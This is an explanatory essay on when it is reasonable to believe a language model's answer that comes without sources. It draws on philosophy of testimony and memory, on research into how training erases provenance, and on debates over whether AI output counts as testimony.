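# When to believe an AI that cannot name its sources

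## What does it mean that an AI cannot name its sources?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people now ask them questions they would once have looked up in an encyclopedia or asked a well-read friend. The answers are fluent but often come without a source. When someone asks for one, the model may have none to give, or may produce one that had nothing to do with the answer.

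Whether anyone is justified in believing such a statement is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy about knowledge and justified belief. The question is much older than computers. Historians work with anonymous chronicles, courts hear witnesses who repeat what others told them, and every adult knows many things without being able to say who taught them.

Suppose someone asks a model three questions: what year the Berlin Wall fell, when a certain nineteenth-century deputy harbour master was born, and what he ate for breakfast on a particular Tuesday in 1871. Many thousands of documents give the year the Wall fell. The birth date is in a parish register and perhaps one local history that copied it. Nobody wrote down the breakfast. Yet a model can answer all three in the same tone, saying that the Wall fell in 1989, that the man was born on 3 May 1824, and that he had bread,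 cold bacon and tea. (The man and these details are invented.) Models often decline questions like the one about breakfast, but when they do answer, the wording may give no sign that the answer is less reliable than the one about the Wall.

### Testimony, warrant and provenance

Philosophers use "testimony" more broadly than courts do, for whatever someone tells others, taken as a ground for believing it. A stranger's directions count, and so does a textbook. Philosophers disagree about what else the word requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a demanding account by C. A. J. Coady, on which the speaker must have the competence, authority or credentials to speak truly on the matter and must address people who need evidence about it. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes speaker testimony, which requires an intention to convey information,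 from hearer testimony, which requires only that the hearer reasonably take the words as conveying it. The broad sense is enough to state the problem, and whether a program can testify at all is a separate question.

In *Proper Functionalism*, Boyce and Plantinga define warrant as whatever makes the difference between knowledge and mere true belief. Warrant makes a belief justified and not merely lucky if true. If the harbour master really did eat cold bacon that Tuesday, someone who took the model's word for it would believe something true but still not know it. A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens warrant, such as the discovery that the same model's answer an hour earlier was porridge.

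Computing borrowed the term "provenance" from archives and the art trade. W3C's *PROV-DM*, a technical standard from the body that maintains many of the web's formats, defines it as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data or thing", and lists judging reliability as one of the uses of that information. A statement's provenance is the chain of people, documents or observations through which it reached the person hearing it. For example, the harbour master's mother told the curate the date, the curate entered it in the register, and a local historian copied it out.

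A person can know a claim's provenance without having warrant to believe it, and vice versa. Someone may trace a piece of gossip through four named neighbours and have no good reason to believe it, while someone else may know that the Wall fell in 1989 and have no idea where they learned it. So an unsourced assertion, meaning a statement offered as true with no usable indication of its provenance, is not worthless for that reason alone. But without the chain of sources, the hearer cannot check whether the curate was careful, whether two accounts go back to the same register, or whether the historian misread a 4 as a 9.

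### How training loses track of documents

When a model answers without looking anything up, it produces the answer from its weights, or parameters. These are the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how the program turns input text into output text. Training sets them in a way that leaves no record of the sources.

Software first splits the training documents into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and joins them into long sequences. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice of packing several documents into one sequence, with only an end marker between them, to keep the processors busy. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program calculates which small change to each parameter would raise the probability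 of the token that actually comes next, and adjusts all the parameters accordingly. It then adjusts the same parameters again for the next batch of text.

Written as a formula, training searches for the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(x^{(i)};\theta),$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th of $m$ documents. The documents have an index and the parameters do not: one $\theta$ serves the whole collection. In the simplest version of the procedure, the parameters at the end are

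$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t,$$

with $\theta_0$ the starting values, $g_t$ the adjustment averaged over batch $t$, and $\eta$ the size of each step. Only the total survives. Nobody can read the separate deposits off a bank balance, and nobody can read the parish register off $\theta_T$. Researchers do have methods for tracing an output back towards training documents, but these work from outside, and a model does not run them when it answers a question.

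Training text does mention sources. If a local history gives a date "according to the parish register", a model may learn the phrase along with the date and later produce both. But the phrase is part of the text the model trained on, not a record that the model learned the date from that local history.

There may also be no single document to record. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further training on about 5,000 statements of the distance between a hidden place, "City 50337", and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. One statement put it 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, but none named the city. When the researchers asked what country City 50337 was in and what people ate there, the model could give answers that fit Paris. The source of "City 50337 is Paris" is thousands of measurements, plus whatever the model had already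 learned about Paris. The ability was patchy, and the model failed to learn some of the hidden patterns in other tasks. But the experiment shows that a true answer can come from a body of text in which no document states it. The harbour master's breakfast may be a similar case. If the model's answer draws on menus, memoirs and price lists of the period, it has some value as a guess about what such men usually ate, but it is not evidence of what he ate that Tuesday.

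Models can carry a faint trace of when they learned something, which somewhat qualifies the claim that training keeps no label of origin. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small model on six sets of facts about people hidden behind invented aliases, one set after another. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could tell aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy. With extra training, the model itself could report the stage at which it had met an alias, with about 80% accuracy on aliases left out of that extra training. After thirty more passes through all the data shuffled together, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 63%, where guessing gives 50%. These results don't show that a model retains a trace of which document taught it something.

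Developers could also put the labels in on purpose. Khalifa and colleagues, who describe ordinary models as often "oblivious to the source(s)" of what they absorb, inserted an identifier into each of 100,000 documents of made-up biographical facts, then trained models to give the identifier with the answer. The models did this reasonably well, even for documents that the citation training had not covered. The researchers first had to stop the model from processing neighbouring documents in a packed sequence together, because otherwise the identifiers became attached to the neighbours' facts. The missing label therefore results from how developers train models and could in principle change. However, each fact in the experiment appeared in exactly one document, so the results don't cover facts that appear in thousands, such as those about the Berlin Wall.

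Training does roughly preserve the effect of repetition. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families for stock index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, assuming that the written record covers prices heavily, scores moderately and lottery draws thinly. They also asked the models to judge whether proposed figures were right. Where coverage was good, the models could both produce and recognise the correct figure. Where it was thinner, they could often recognise a correct figure that they could not produce, and where it was thinnest, they could do neither. They did not fully manage both for the lottery in any year. The researchers had no access to the training data and could not count documents, so the link to coverage is an inference, though a natural one. On the same scale,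 the Wall is at the well-covered end, the birth date is nearer the thin end, and the breakfast is beyond it.

A second result from Davidson and colleagues shows one problem with losing provenance. They taught smaller open models an invented fact, then retrained them on a version with a different answer. The models gave the new answer when asked the question directly, but still confirmed the old one when asked to check it. The researchers attribute this to the lack of any training text saying the old version was wrong, whereas a librarian with two dated editions could tell from the dates which was newer.

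### Three ways an answer can reach the reader

A model may give the harbour master's birth date and nothing else. That is the bare case, an unsourced assertion in the full sense.

The model may instead add a reference, say to a history of the port published in 1891, without having looked anything up. It is recalling the source from memory, and it generates the title from the same parameters, and by the same process, as the date. The book may exist and may contain the date, but the reader now has two unsourced claims, one about a man and one about a book, and needs a reason to believe each. Even if the reference is correct, the reader learns only where to find the claim, not where the model got it. The reference is still useful because the reader can look it up.

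The system may instead search the web or an archive when it receives a question, add what it finds to the model's input, and have the model write with that text in view. This is called retrieval, and it lets a person trace the answer to a web page and from there, possibly, to the register. But Khalifa and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that the model relied on the retrieved text rather than its parameters. The page may also fail to support the sentence. Some systems write the answer first and then look for a supporting document, so the document played no part in producing the answer, although the link on the screen looks the same.

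A reader often cannot tell a recalled reference from a retrieved one, because the two can have identical formatting. A single reply may also take one sentence from a web page and the next from the model's weights, so the reader has to ask where each statement came from.

### What people keep when they forget a source

Human memory doesn't keep proper records of its sources either. Johnson and Mitchell explain in *Source Monitoring*, an encyclopedia entry on how people work out the origins of their memories, that a memory does not typically come with a label specifying what it is. People infer the origin from the details. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers a news story as sound without pictures and may conclude that it came from the radio. People also go by plausibility. *Source memory for advertisements* describes how a person may decide that a remark must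 have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. A model seems to do something similar when it attaches a likely-sounding reference to a date.

The extreme form of this loss is source amnesia, in which a person retains a fact but has no memory of learning it. *Retrieval without Recollection* (Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan, 1984) begins with a patient the psychologist Édouard Claparède observed in 1911. She could repeat details of a story he had read to her a few minutes before, but she denied that anyone had read her a story and said the idea had simply passed through her mind.

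To study this, Schacter and his colleagues had two experimenters read out invented facts, such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman, which nobody could have learned anywhere else. When eight patients with severe memory disorders recalled a fact, they did not trace it to either experimenter 39% of the time. One patient correctly recalled the invented fact that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats, but said she had got it from a newspaper article. When healthy students recalled a fact after a week, they named the right experimenter 58% of the time, the wrong one 36% of the time, and a source outside the experiment only 6% of the time.

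So the students often forgot which of the two people had told them a fact, but nearly always remembered that it was one of them. This finding comes from twelve students tested after one week. Schacter and colleagues acknowledge that people forget more about their sources over the years, and give the example of first hearing that George Washington was the first president. But when asked about famous people, even their patients answered correctly and attributed their knowledge to sensible sources such as school or television.

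A person who has forgotten the source of a fact can usually still say something about how they might have learned it. They may know whether they ever worked in an archive or visited the port, whether they are recalling or guessing, and roughly how old the memory is. An answer like "I think it was in a register, it certainly wasn't in the newspapers" is weak provenance, but a listener can use it, and further questions may improve it. When a model is asked the same questions about something it absorbed in training, it generates the answer from the same parameters that produced the original claim. The answer may be a sensible guess about where such facts are usually written down, but it cannot be a recollection of reading the source, because training left the model no memory of the occasion.

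*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) makes this contrast central. It argues that models have no episodic memory, no trace of what happened when, and that a fluent answer merges many different sources into one text. It also claims that models have no metacognition, meaning no ability to monitor their own certainty or error. That claim is too strong. The trace of training order and direct tests of source monitoring in models both give reason to doubt it.

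Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six open models a task that psychologists use with people. Each model saw pairs of words in which either the user had supplied the second word or the model had to invent it. The model later had to say who had produced each second word and rate its confidence. When asked immediately, the models identified all of their own words, the best models identified nearly all of the user's, and confidence was higher when the judgment was right. When asked only after a whole block of pairs, they correctly identified 66% of the user's words and 48% of their own, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and confidence no longer tracked accuracy overall. These are modest models by the standards of late 2026, and the test covers only a conversation in which each word had one definite author. In training, the same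 fact may have had thousands of authors, and the model was never required to tell them apart.

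## May we believe a speaker who cannot say how they know?

A visitor to the deputy harbour master's home town meets a retired postman, who mentions that the deputy harbour master was born on 3 May 1824. The visitor asks how he knows. The postman can't say. He has known the date for years, but he doesn't remember reading it or being told it, and he has never been in an archive.

Philosophers of testimony disagree about whether the visitor may believe him, mostly because they disagree about what a hearer needs before relying on anyone's word at all. Few of them had forgetful speakers in mind, so their answers about the postman have to come from what they wrote about speakers in general. (They were also writing about people, and whether a machine's answers fit their theories is a separate matter.)

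### Reasons to trust

David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that people learn from experience to trust testimony, as they learn that June is warmer than December. Nobody can see in advance any connection between a report and a fact, so the only ground for belief is "our observation of the veracity of human testimony" and of how facts usually turn out as witnesses report them. Experience also shows that witnesses are usually right because people have fairly good memories, mostly incline towards the truth, and feel ashamed when caught lying.

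Trust of this kind comes in degrees. Hume has the hearer weigh the cases that support an expectation against those that contradict it. A hundred against fifty leaves the matter doubtful, while a hundred against one gives strong assurance. He also lists grounds for suspicion, such as witnesses contradicting one another, having something to gain, or speaking too hesitantly or too vehemently. A missing source is not on the list, though he adds that there are many others. For Hume, the postman's forgetfulness would matter only as far as experience showed that people who can't say where they got a date tend to get it wrong, and a visitor who has just stepped off the train has no such experience.

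Philosophers now call this position reductionism, because it reduces the justification for believing testimony to perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions: the hearer must have positive reasons to think the speaker's testimony reliable, those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony, and the hearer must have no unanswered reason to doubt the testimony.

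The ban on supporting testimony with more testimony is hard to follow. C. A. J. Coady, whose *Testimony* (1992) did much to revive the subject, asked whose observation Hume meant by "our observation". Hardly anyone has personally checked more than a small part of what they have heard about medicine, history or foreign countries. If Hume meant the pooled observation of mankind, each person knows about that pool only from other people's reports, so the argument is circular.

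Elizabeth Fricker argues that a hearer needs grounds for trusting this speaker on this subject on this occasion, a view philosophers call local reductionism. She doesn't try to show that testimony is reliable in general, and she thinks hearers don't need to either. Its reliability varies too much for that, since people are good on what music they like and much worse on politics. Hearers get their grounds partly by monitoring the speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence. Fricker allows that much of this monitoring is unconscious, but she considers a hearer who doesn't do it gullible, even if the speaker is honest and right.

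This is why we ask "How do you know?" The answer helps the hearer judge whether the speaker is competent. If the speaker can't say, the hearer loses one of his best checks, but not all of them. The visitor can still notice whether the postman separates what he is sure of from what he half remembers, and whether other things he has said about the port were right. The postman's admission even counts a little in his favour, since a man who was making up dates could easily have made up a book too.

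Critics complain that Fricker asks too much. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without being able to assess them. A traveller in a foreign city can ask a stranger the way to her hotel and seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows almost nothing about him. Some critics also cite psychological evidence that people are bad at spotting false statements, in which case monitoring may not achieve much. Fricker replies by exempting children while they are still learning how the world works. Tim Kenyon responds to the case of the stranger by arguing that the context can supply reasons for belief even when the hearer knows little about the speaker. For example, people usually know the streets they live in. Other researchers interpret the psychological evidence differently, and it is in any case more worrying for judgements of sincerity than of competence, since a hearer can tell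 that a postman knows the addresses without reading his face.

### A right to trust

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, thought that trust comes first and experience then restrains it. In his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), which *The Philosophy of Reid* reprints, he argued that nature gives people a disposition to speak the truth and a matching disposition to believe what others tell them. People need a motive only to lie, and he reckoned that even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. He also argued that children start by believing everything and learn distrust later, whereas if trust came from experience, they would be the most suspicious people of all. If adults waited for evidence, most could not find "reasons for believing the thousandth part of what is told them".

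The point about children concerns where trust comes from, and a natural tendency can still be a bad one. Reid's comparison of testimony with the senses is stronger. People believe there is a tree outside without first proving that their eyes are reliable. If they may rely on perception without such proof, it is hard to see why testimony should have to meet a higher standard. But the comparison has a gap, because the disposition to speak the truth secures only a connection "between our words and our thoughts", as Reid puts it. The visitor therefore learns what the postman thinks, but whether the postman is right about the day the harbour master was born depends on his memory and on whoever told him.

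Coady argues that if a community's reports never matched the facts, an outsider could not work out what its words meant, and its own children could not learn the language. So any community with a language for reporting things must make many true reports. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* calls this argument Davidsonian, after Donald Davidson's work on interpretation. The argument works well for talk about rain, dinner and who is at the door, but people could be wrong about nearly every nineteenth-century date of birth and still understand one another.

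In *Content preservation*, Tyler Burge (1993) starts from long mathematical proofs. A mathematician who reaches the last line no longer has the early lines in view and remembers only having gone through them. Burge agrees with Descartes that she still knows the result by demonstration. He thinks memory keeps the result available without adding a premise to the proof, and that testimony plays a similar role between people. He therefore holds that people may accept what others present to them as true, provided they understand it, "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so".

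Burge calls warrant of this kind an entitlement. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, borrows the term for something a person merely relies on, as opposed to a justification, which the person could cite. The postman can't cite any grounds for the date, but if he once had good ones, Burge can hold that they still support his belief and, through it, the visitor's. If he never had any, the visitor may still be within her rights to take his word, but he has no grounds to pass on.

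Some philosophers hold that testimony literally passes on the speaker's evidence, so that the hearer's belief rests on the same evidence the speaker had. Nick Leonard offers a counterexample. One detective has excellent evidence that Steph, acting alone, stole the curry from a restaurant, and another has equally good evidence that Seth, acting alone, stole it. Each tells a listener only that there was exactly one thief. The listener seems justified in believing this. But if her belief rested on the detectives' evidence, it would not be justified, because the two bodies of evidence conflict and together no longer support there being a single thief.

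### What takes the right away

Critics usually object that Reid, Coady and Burge license gullibility. Fricker's example is an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, about whom the reader knows nothing good or bad. In Jennifer Lackey's example, aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no specific reason to doubt the report, yet believing it seems irrational. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson reply that a hearer must also be alert enough that she would notice any signs of error. This handles the notebook case fairly well, because nobody knows how to recognize dishonesty in aliens, so the finder could not be alert to it.

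Some defeaters are reasons to think a claim false, such as a gravestone with a different date. Others are reasons to doubt the claim's support, as when the visitor hears that the postman invents dates for tourists. A defeater can itself be defeated, for example if the story about the postman came from a neighbour with a grudge, which is why the definitions refer to undefeated defeaters. Hinchman also counts evidence that the hearer should have had, even if she was too lazy to get it.

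If the postman's "no idea" is a defeater, it casts doubt on how he learned the date rather than contradicting the date itself. How much doubt it casts depends on what people normally remember. A man who says his sister got married last Saturday, but can't say whether he was there or who told him, gives his hearer a reason to doubt him. But people seldom remember where they learned a bit of local history thirty years ago, so the same reply from the postman gives very little reason for doubt.

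### Vouching for a claim

Hume and Fricker treat a statement rather like a thermometer reading, which a person may or may not have grounds to rely on. Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think this leaves out what speakers do when they tell somebody something. A fingerprint in a shop is evidence that someone was there whether or not they meant to leave it, but a speaker's assurance counts in favour of a claim only because the speaker means it to. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran (2005) says that the speaker openly takes responsibility for the truth of the statement, and that this gives the hearer a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence.

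In Hinchman's version, telling is an invitation to trust. If a woman tells a man that it is noon and he doesn't take this as a reason to believe it, she can feel slighted in a way she could not if he had only overheard her telling someone else. In return, she is answerable to him if somebody challenges him about the time. He can ask her for a reason, and if she has none, she has misled him. Hinchman adds that everyday standards for such a reason are not very high. The postman might meet them by saying that he has lived in the town for seventy years and reads whatever he can find about the port.

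On this account, naming a source can weaken an act of telling. Hinchman imagines someone who remarks that the liar paradox is much older than St Paul, but then says "don't take my word for it" and sends the listener to Diogenes Laertius, an ancient biographer of philosophers. The speaker still asserts the claim but no longer asks for trust, because the listener can rely on the book instead. The postman has no book to offer, so he can only vouch for the date himself or take it back.

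Lackey objects with the case of an eavesdropper. A friend tells someone that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. Both listeners know the speaker equally well and are equally good judges of testimony. Only the person addressed received an assurance, and it is hard to see why that should make their belief any better justified than Evelyn's. Hinchman would answer that Evelyn has to reason from evidence of the speaker's reliability, while the person addressed may simply trust the speaker, and that only that person can complain if the speaker was careless. This is true, but a right to complain doesn't make the shop any more likely to be open. In *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Schmitt grants that an assurance can give a practical reason to trust someone but denies that it is enough to give a reason to think the claim true.

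Schmitt also objects to Moran's comparison between assuring and promising. Someone who rashly promises to weed a garden still has to weed it, and the owner has good reason to rely on the promise, but someone who rashly assures a friend that it rained in Portland gives the friend no good reason to believe it. Moran himself accepts that an assurance is a good reason only if the speaker is sincere and has "discharged his epistemic responsibilities" towards the belief. Hinchman similarly holds that trust gives no warrant when the speaker is untrustworthy on the subject. Faulkner (2021), in *The presumption of assurance*, also starts from the problem that speakers lie and claim things they have no authority to back up, and argues that the reason for belief comes from the trust that people place in tellings. So although the postman can take responsibility this afternoon for the date he gives, the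 value of his word still depends on what he read or heard years ago.

### Whether the speaker has to know

Many philosophers think that a hearer can get knowledge from a speaker's word only if the speaker has it. They compare testimony with memory, since nobody can remember what they never knew. This requirement is half of the transmission view. The other half is that if the speaker knows something, and the hearer believes it on the speaker's word and has no undefeated defeater, then the hearer knows it too.

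Lackey rejects both halves. She describes Stella, a devoutly Christian teacher who has read the textbooks on evolution but doesn't believe them. Stella thinks her job is to teach what the evidence supports, so she tells her fourth-grade class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her. Lackey argues that they come to know it, although Stella can't know what she doesn't believe. Her example against the other half is Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes anything Kevin tells him. Kevin truthfully tells Quinn that he is moving to Brooklyn. Lackey argues that Quinn doesn't know this, because he would have believed it however much evidence he had that Kevin was lying or joking.

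Lackey concludes that people learn from what speakers say, not from what they believe. Philosophy Now's review of her book *Learning from Words* contrasts this "statement view" with the dominant "belief view". Stella's private convictions do no harm because her statements are reliable. Lackey also requires hearers to have enough reasons of their own that relying on the speaker isn't irrational.

Critics reply that somebody further back in the chain knows. The biologists behind Stella's textbooks know about human evolution, even if Stella does not believe what she teaches the children. This reply preserves a version of the transmission view, but only by dropping any requirement on the speaker. Lackey also has a case in which nobody further back knows. An eye doctor wrongly tells Persia that her drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. She ignores him, sees a badger in the car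 park, and later tells a friend about it. After that warning she should not have believed her eyes, yet her friend, who never heard the warning, seems to learn that there was a badger.

That verdict is less secure than the one about the children, since a single extra fact about Persia's afternoon would give the friend a reason for doubt. But in both stories the words have a reliable origin. Stella faithfully teaches what biologists have found, and Persia has good eyesight. Goldberg describes a case where the words have no such origin. Wilma has known Fred for years as an honest man, and she listens as carefully as ever when he tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. This time Fred is making it up, but by luck Barney was there. Wilma has a true belief and has done nothing wrong, but she doesn't seem to know where Barney was.

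David Barnett questions whether the speaker's reliability should settle what the hearer is justified in believing. He imagines a driver who hears from Rebecca that one motorway is jammed and from Umar that another is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar isn't, but the driver cannot tell which is which. It would be strange if she were justified in believing one and not the other. A reasonable conclusion from the two cases is that a hearer can be blameless in believing a speaker whose word could not have given her knowledge.

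### Grounds that are borrowed or lost

Lackey also thinks that a speaker can know something and still be in no position to assert it. In her example, Matilda is an experienced oncologist. On Matilda's day off, a competent colleague reviews a patient's test results and has time to tell her only the diagnosis before the appointment. Matilda then tells the patient that he has pancreatic cancer.

Matilda, a specialist, knows her patient's diagnosis only because a reliable colleague told her. Lackey calls this isolated second-hand knowledge because it comes entirely from what someone else said, and Matilda knows nothing else relevant. Lackey holds that Matilda is not entitled to state the diagnosis flatly, because a patient expects a specialist to know the grounds for a diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself. If Lackey is right, knowing something does not always give a person the right to assert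 it.

Critics answer that doctors and scientists pass on colleagues' findings all the time, and that medicine could hardly divide its labour otherwise. They add that Lackey must, awkwardly, sometimes let a speaker assert one thing but not another that follows from it. Suppose Matilda may say that her colleague has discovered that the patient has cancer. It follows that the patient has cancer, but Matilda may not say so. One might also wonder whether Matilda's fault is in what she knows or in how she conducts herself as a doctor.

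The patient's position differs from Matilda's. He has good grounds for believing the diagnosis, since one oncologist examined the results and another repeated the conclusion accurately. But Matilda can't answer his further questions, such as how large the tumour is or whether the scan could be read another way, and if a new result came in, she couldn't say whether it changed anything. She can, however, tell him which colleague to ask, which the postman can't do.

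The best-known case of forgotten evidence comes from Alvin Goldman. Sally became convinced that broccoli is healthy when she read an article in the science section of the *New York Times*. A year later she still believes it, but she has forgotten where she learned it and has met no further evidence either way. *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence* (Sakuragi, 2024) explains that Goldman counts her belief as justified, and as knowledge if true, because she acquired it properly. He used the case against the view that only a person's present mental states can justify a belief, since Sally's present mental states include no memory of the article.

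Earl Conee and Richard Feldman reply that Sally still has other support for her belief. The memory comes to her vividly and with a feeling of confidence, and she has probably picked up other evidence that vegetables of that sort are healthy. Goldman then supposes that Sally got the same belief from the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid, and has forgotten that source too. Her memory feels exactly the same, so if the feeling justified her belief in the first case, it would also do so here, and Goldman thinks it plainly doesn't. Michael Huemer similarly argues that if a man adopts a belief by wishful thinking and by the next day has forgotten how he came to hold it, it would be odd for forgetting alone to make the belief justified.

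Goldman's opponents have possible replies. Barnett, in *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence*, distinguishes a form of internalism that counts a person's past mental states along with the present ones, so Sally's reading of the article can still matter. Sakuragi denies that we keep beliefs passively. He argues that people who lose every ground for a belief usually lose the belief too, so if Sally still has hers, she probably also has a web of related dispositions that helped her keep it and can now support it.

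Suppose Sally tells a neighbour that broccoli is healthy. She would say it in the same words and with the same confidence whichever paper she had read. Burge, Moran and Lackey would all let her forget which paper it was. But Burge requires her to have had grounds that memory could preserve, Moran requires her to have formed the belief responsibly, and Lackey requires her statements to be reliable, which they won't be if she repeats the tabloids. Hume and Fricker look instead at the neighbour's reasons for trusting Sally. These might be good even when this particular fact came from the *Enquirer*, but they would be reasons to think that Sally doesn't generally believe rubbish.

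So most of these philosophers can excuse a lost source on the assumption that somebody competent once did some sorting of good information from bad. In the good case, the newspaper's editors did part of it, and Sally did the rest by taking the science section seriously. A woman who reads both papers but believes only the reliable one will, ten years later, have forgotten nearly all her sources and still hold mostly well-founded beliefs. Her sister, who believes everything in both, will have forgotten just as much. We may not be able to tell from any single belief which sister holds it. The visitor in the port would therefore do better to find out what sort of stories the postman tends to believe than to keep pressing him about this date.

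The sorting also has to survive storage in memory. *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory* (Frise 2017) describes the orthodox view that a belief which began justified stays justified for as long as memory retains it, barring defeaters, and then uses findings from psychology to raise dilemmas for that view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, most researchers now think that remembering normally involves constructing new content, not simply replaying a record. Kourken Michaelian argues that this does not in general make memory less accurate. Still, it means that a careful curate and a sound parish register are not quite enough, because the postman's memory of the date could have changed from 1842 to 1824 over thirty years.

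## Is an AI's answer testimony, and does that decide whether to believe it?

Suppose the visitor to the port asks a chatbot instead of the postman. It answers from its weights that the deputy harbour master was born on 3 May 1824, the same answer the postman would have given. Some philosophers think nobody has told her anything. Others think the chatbot has told her something, or has done something close enough to telling that it needs a new word. If theories about human speakers apply to the chatbot, she may have some right to take its word. Otherwise, she may have to treat its answer like a thermometer reading, or perhaps like a line in a play.

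### Someone to answer for it

Sparrow and Flenady argue in *The Testimony Gap* (2025) that someone who gets an answer from an AI has heard from nobody. They start from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that asserting something is an act for which others can hold the speaker responsible. Someone who says that a coin is pure copper commits herself to its conducting electricity and not being aluminium, and she owes reasons to anyone who doubts her. An assertion can also commit the speaker to acting in certain ways. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but has no thought of grabbing a favourite toy and running, and so can't yet mean the sentence.

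Most writers on the ethics of AI agree that nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does. Sparrow and Flenady conclude from this that machines don't assert anything and that their output, by itself, gives no reason for belief. They call this the testimony gap, after the "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and it seems unfair to blame any of the people involved. Their conclusion depends only on the premise that most writers already accept, but they also give their own reason for that premise. They argue that responsibility makes sense only for something that could feel remorse, and that we could never tell remorse from its imitation in a thing without a face or a body like ours.

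A person can fill this gap by vouching for the machine. Sparrow and Flenady think this happens so often that people don't notice it, and that someone who seems to rely on a machine usually relies on the designer, regulator or colleague who vouched for it. The person vouching normally needs a way to assess whether the machine works, and a reputation among her peers for sound judgement. If the output turns out to be wrong, she can't pass responsibility back to the machine, because relying on it may excuse her but doesn't justify what she said.

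The trouble with this argument is that an output can be evidence even if no one vouches for it. Brandom describes a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. It does so reliably, without knowing that red things are coloured or that they aren't green. Brandom allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is in front of the bird, because the two reliably go together. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to these squawks, though elsewhere they call an output with no one to vouch for it "evidentially worthless". If the comparison holds, the output is evidence for anyone who knows about the correlation, and the stronger the correlation, the better the evidence. They reply that whoever draws the inference takes responsibility for it, which is true, but the inference is good because the parrot is reliable. They also concede that it may be enough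 for a person of sound judgement to have watched a machine get things right over time, without a full explanation of how it works.

Hardly anyone vouches for the chatbot's answer about the harbour master's birthday. The companies that run chatbots generally warn users that answers may be wrong. So on this view the visitor has no testimony. She also has little evidence that the date is right, unless she or someone she trusts has found out how often the chatbot gets obscure local dates right.

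One detail of Sparrow and Flenady's argument is now dated. They remark that ChatGPT can't stop when a light turns red, and they take this as a sign that it lacks the practical side of the concept. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes models that increasingly pursue goals of inquiry on their own. The comparison with the two-year-old is weaker for software that acts on its own statements, although such software is still just as hard to blame.

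TsviBT (2025) makes a blunter version of the complaint in a LessWrong post, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. The post argues that readers care about the thinking behind words at least as much as the words, so two identical texts can deserve different treatment. People stake some reputation on what they assert, and their listeners remember who was right about what. Listeners can also trace a claim back to its source. In the post's example, David thinks everyone should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve. David has only one accuser, and he can discover this only if Carol and Bob can say whom they relied on. TsviBT complains that generated text adds "unsourced claims in the water", which readers mistake for a consensus that nobody reached.

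That harm is real, but it comes from the missing sources rather than from the AI's lack of a mind. Large numbers of people who passed on claims but forgot where they had heard them would do the same harm.

Several commenters thought the post claimed too much. The post says that no mind behind the text is carrying out investigations, correcting itself or gathering new information, but one reader pointed out that GPT-5 had written code and corrected its own work during a task. TsviBT replied that "investigations" meant the kind that lead to new concepts, which another commenter considered an unusual use of the word. Another reader said that passing off a model's text as one's own is bad manners regardless of what models are, and that nearly the same is true of hiring a ghostwriter. TsviBT could accept much of this, since the post also holds that generated text isn't the poster's testimony even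 if the model has a mind.

The most useful reply compares two imaginary posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1.) The other collects first-person accounts of human rights abuses from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If a model turns out to have written both, the number is as valuable as before, because readers can easily check it, while the stories are worthless. The harbour master's birthday is somewhere in between, because the visitor could check it against the parish register but depends on the source until she does. What he ate for breakfast is much more like the veterans' stories, since only someone who was there could have reported it.

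### A category for machines

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, agrees that machines fail the usual tests. Philosophers tend to require that a testifier intends to testify, that others can judge her as a rational and responsible person, and that they can trust her in the full sense, in which she could betray them and not merely disappoint them. But people plainly do pick up beliefs from chatbots, so Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions:

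1. The output states a proposition, or the hearer can infer one from it.
2. An AI generates the output and an algorithm delivers it, with no other human directly involved.
3. The hearer perceives it much as she would perceive the same testimony from a human being.

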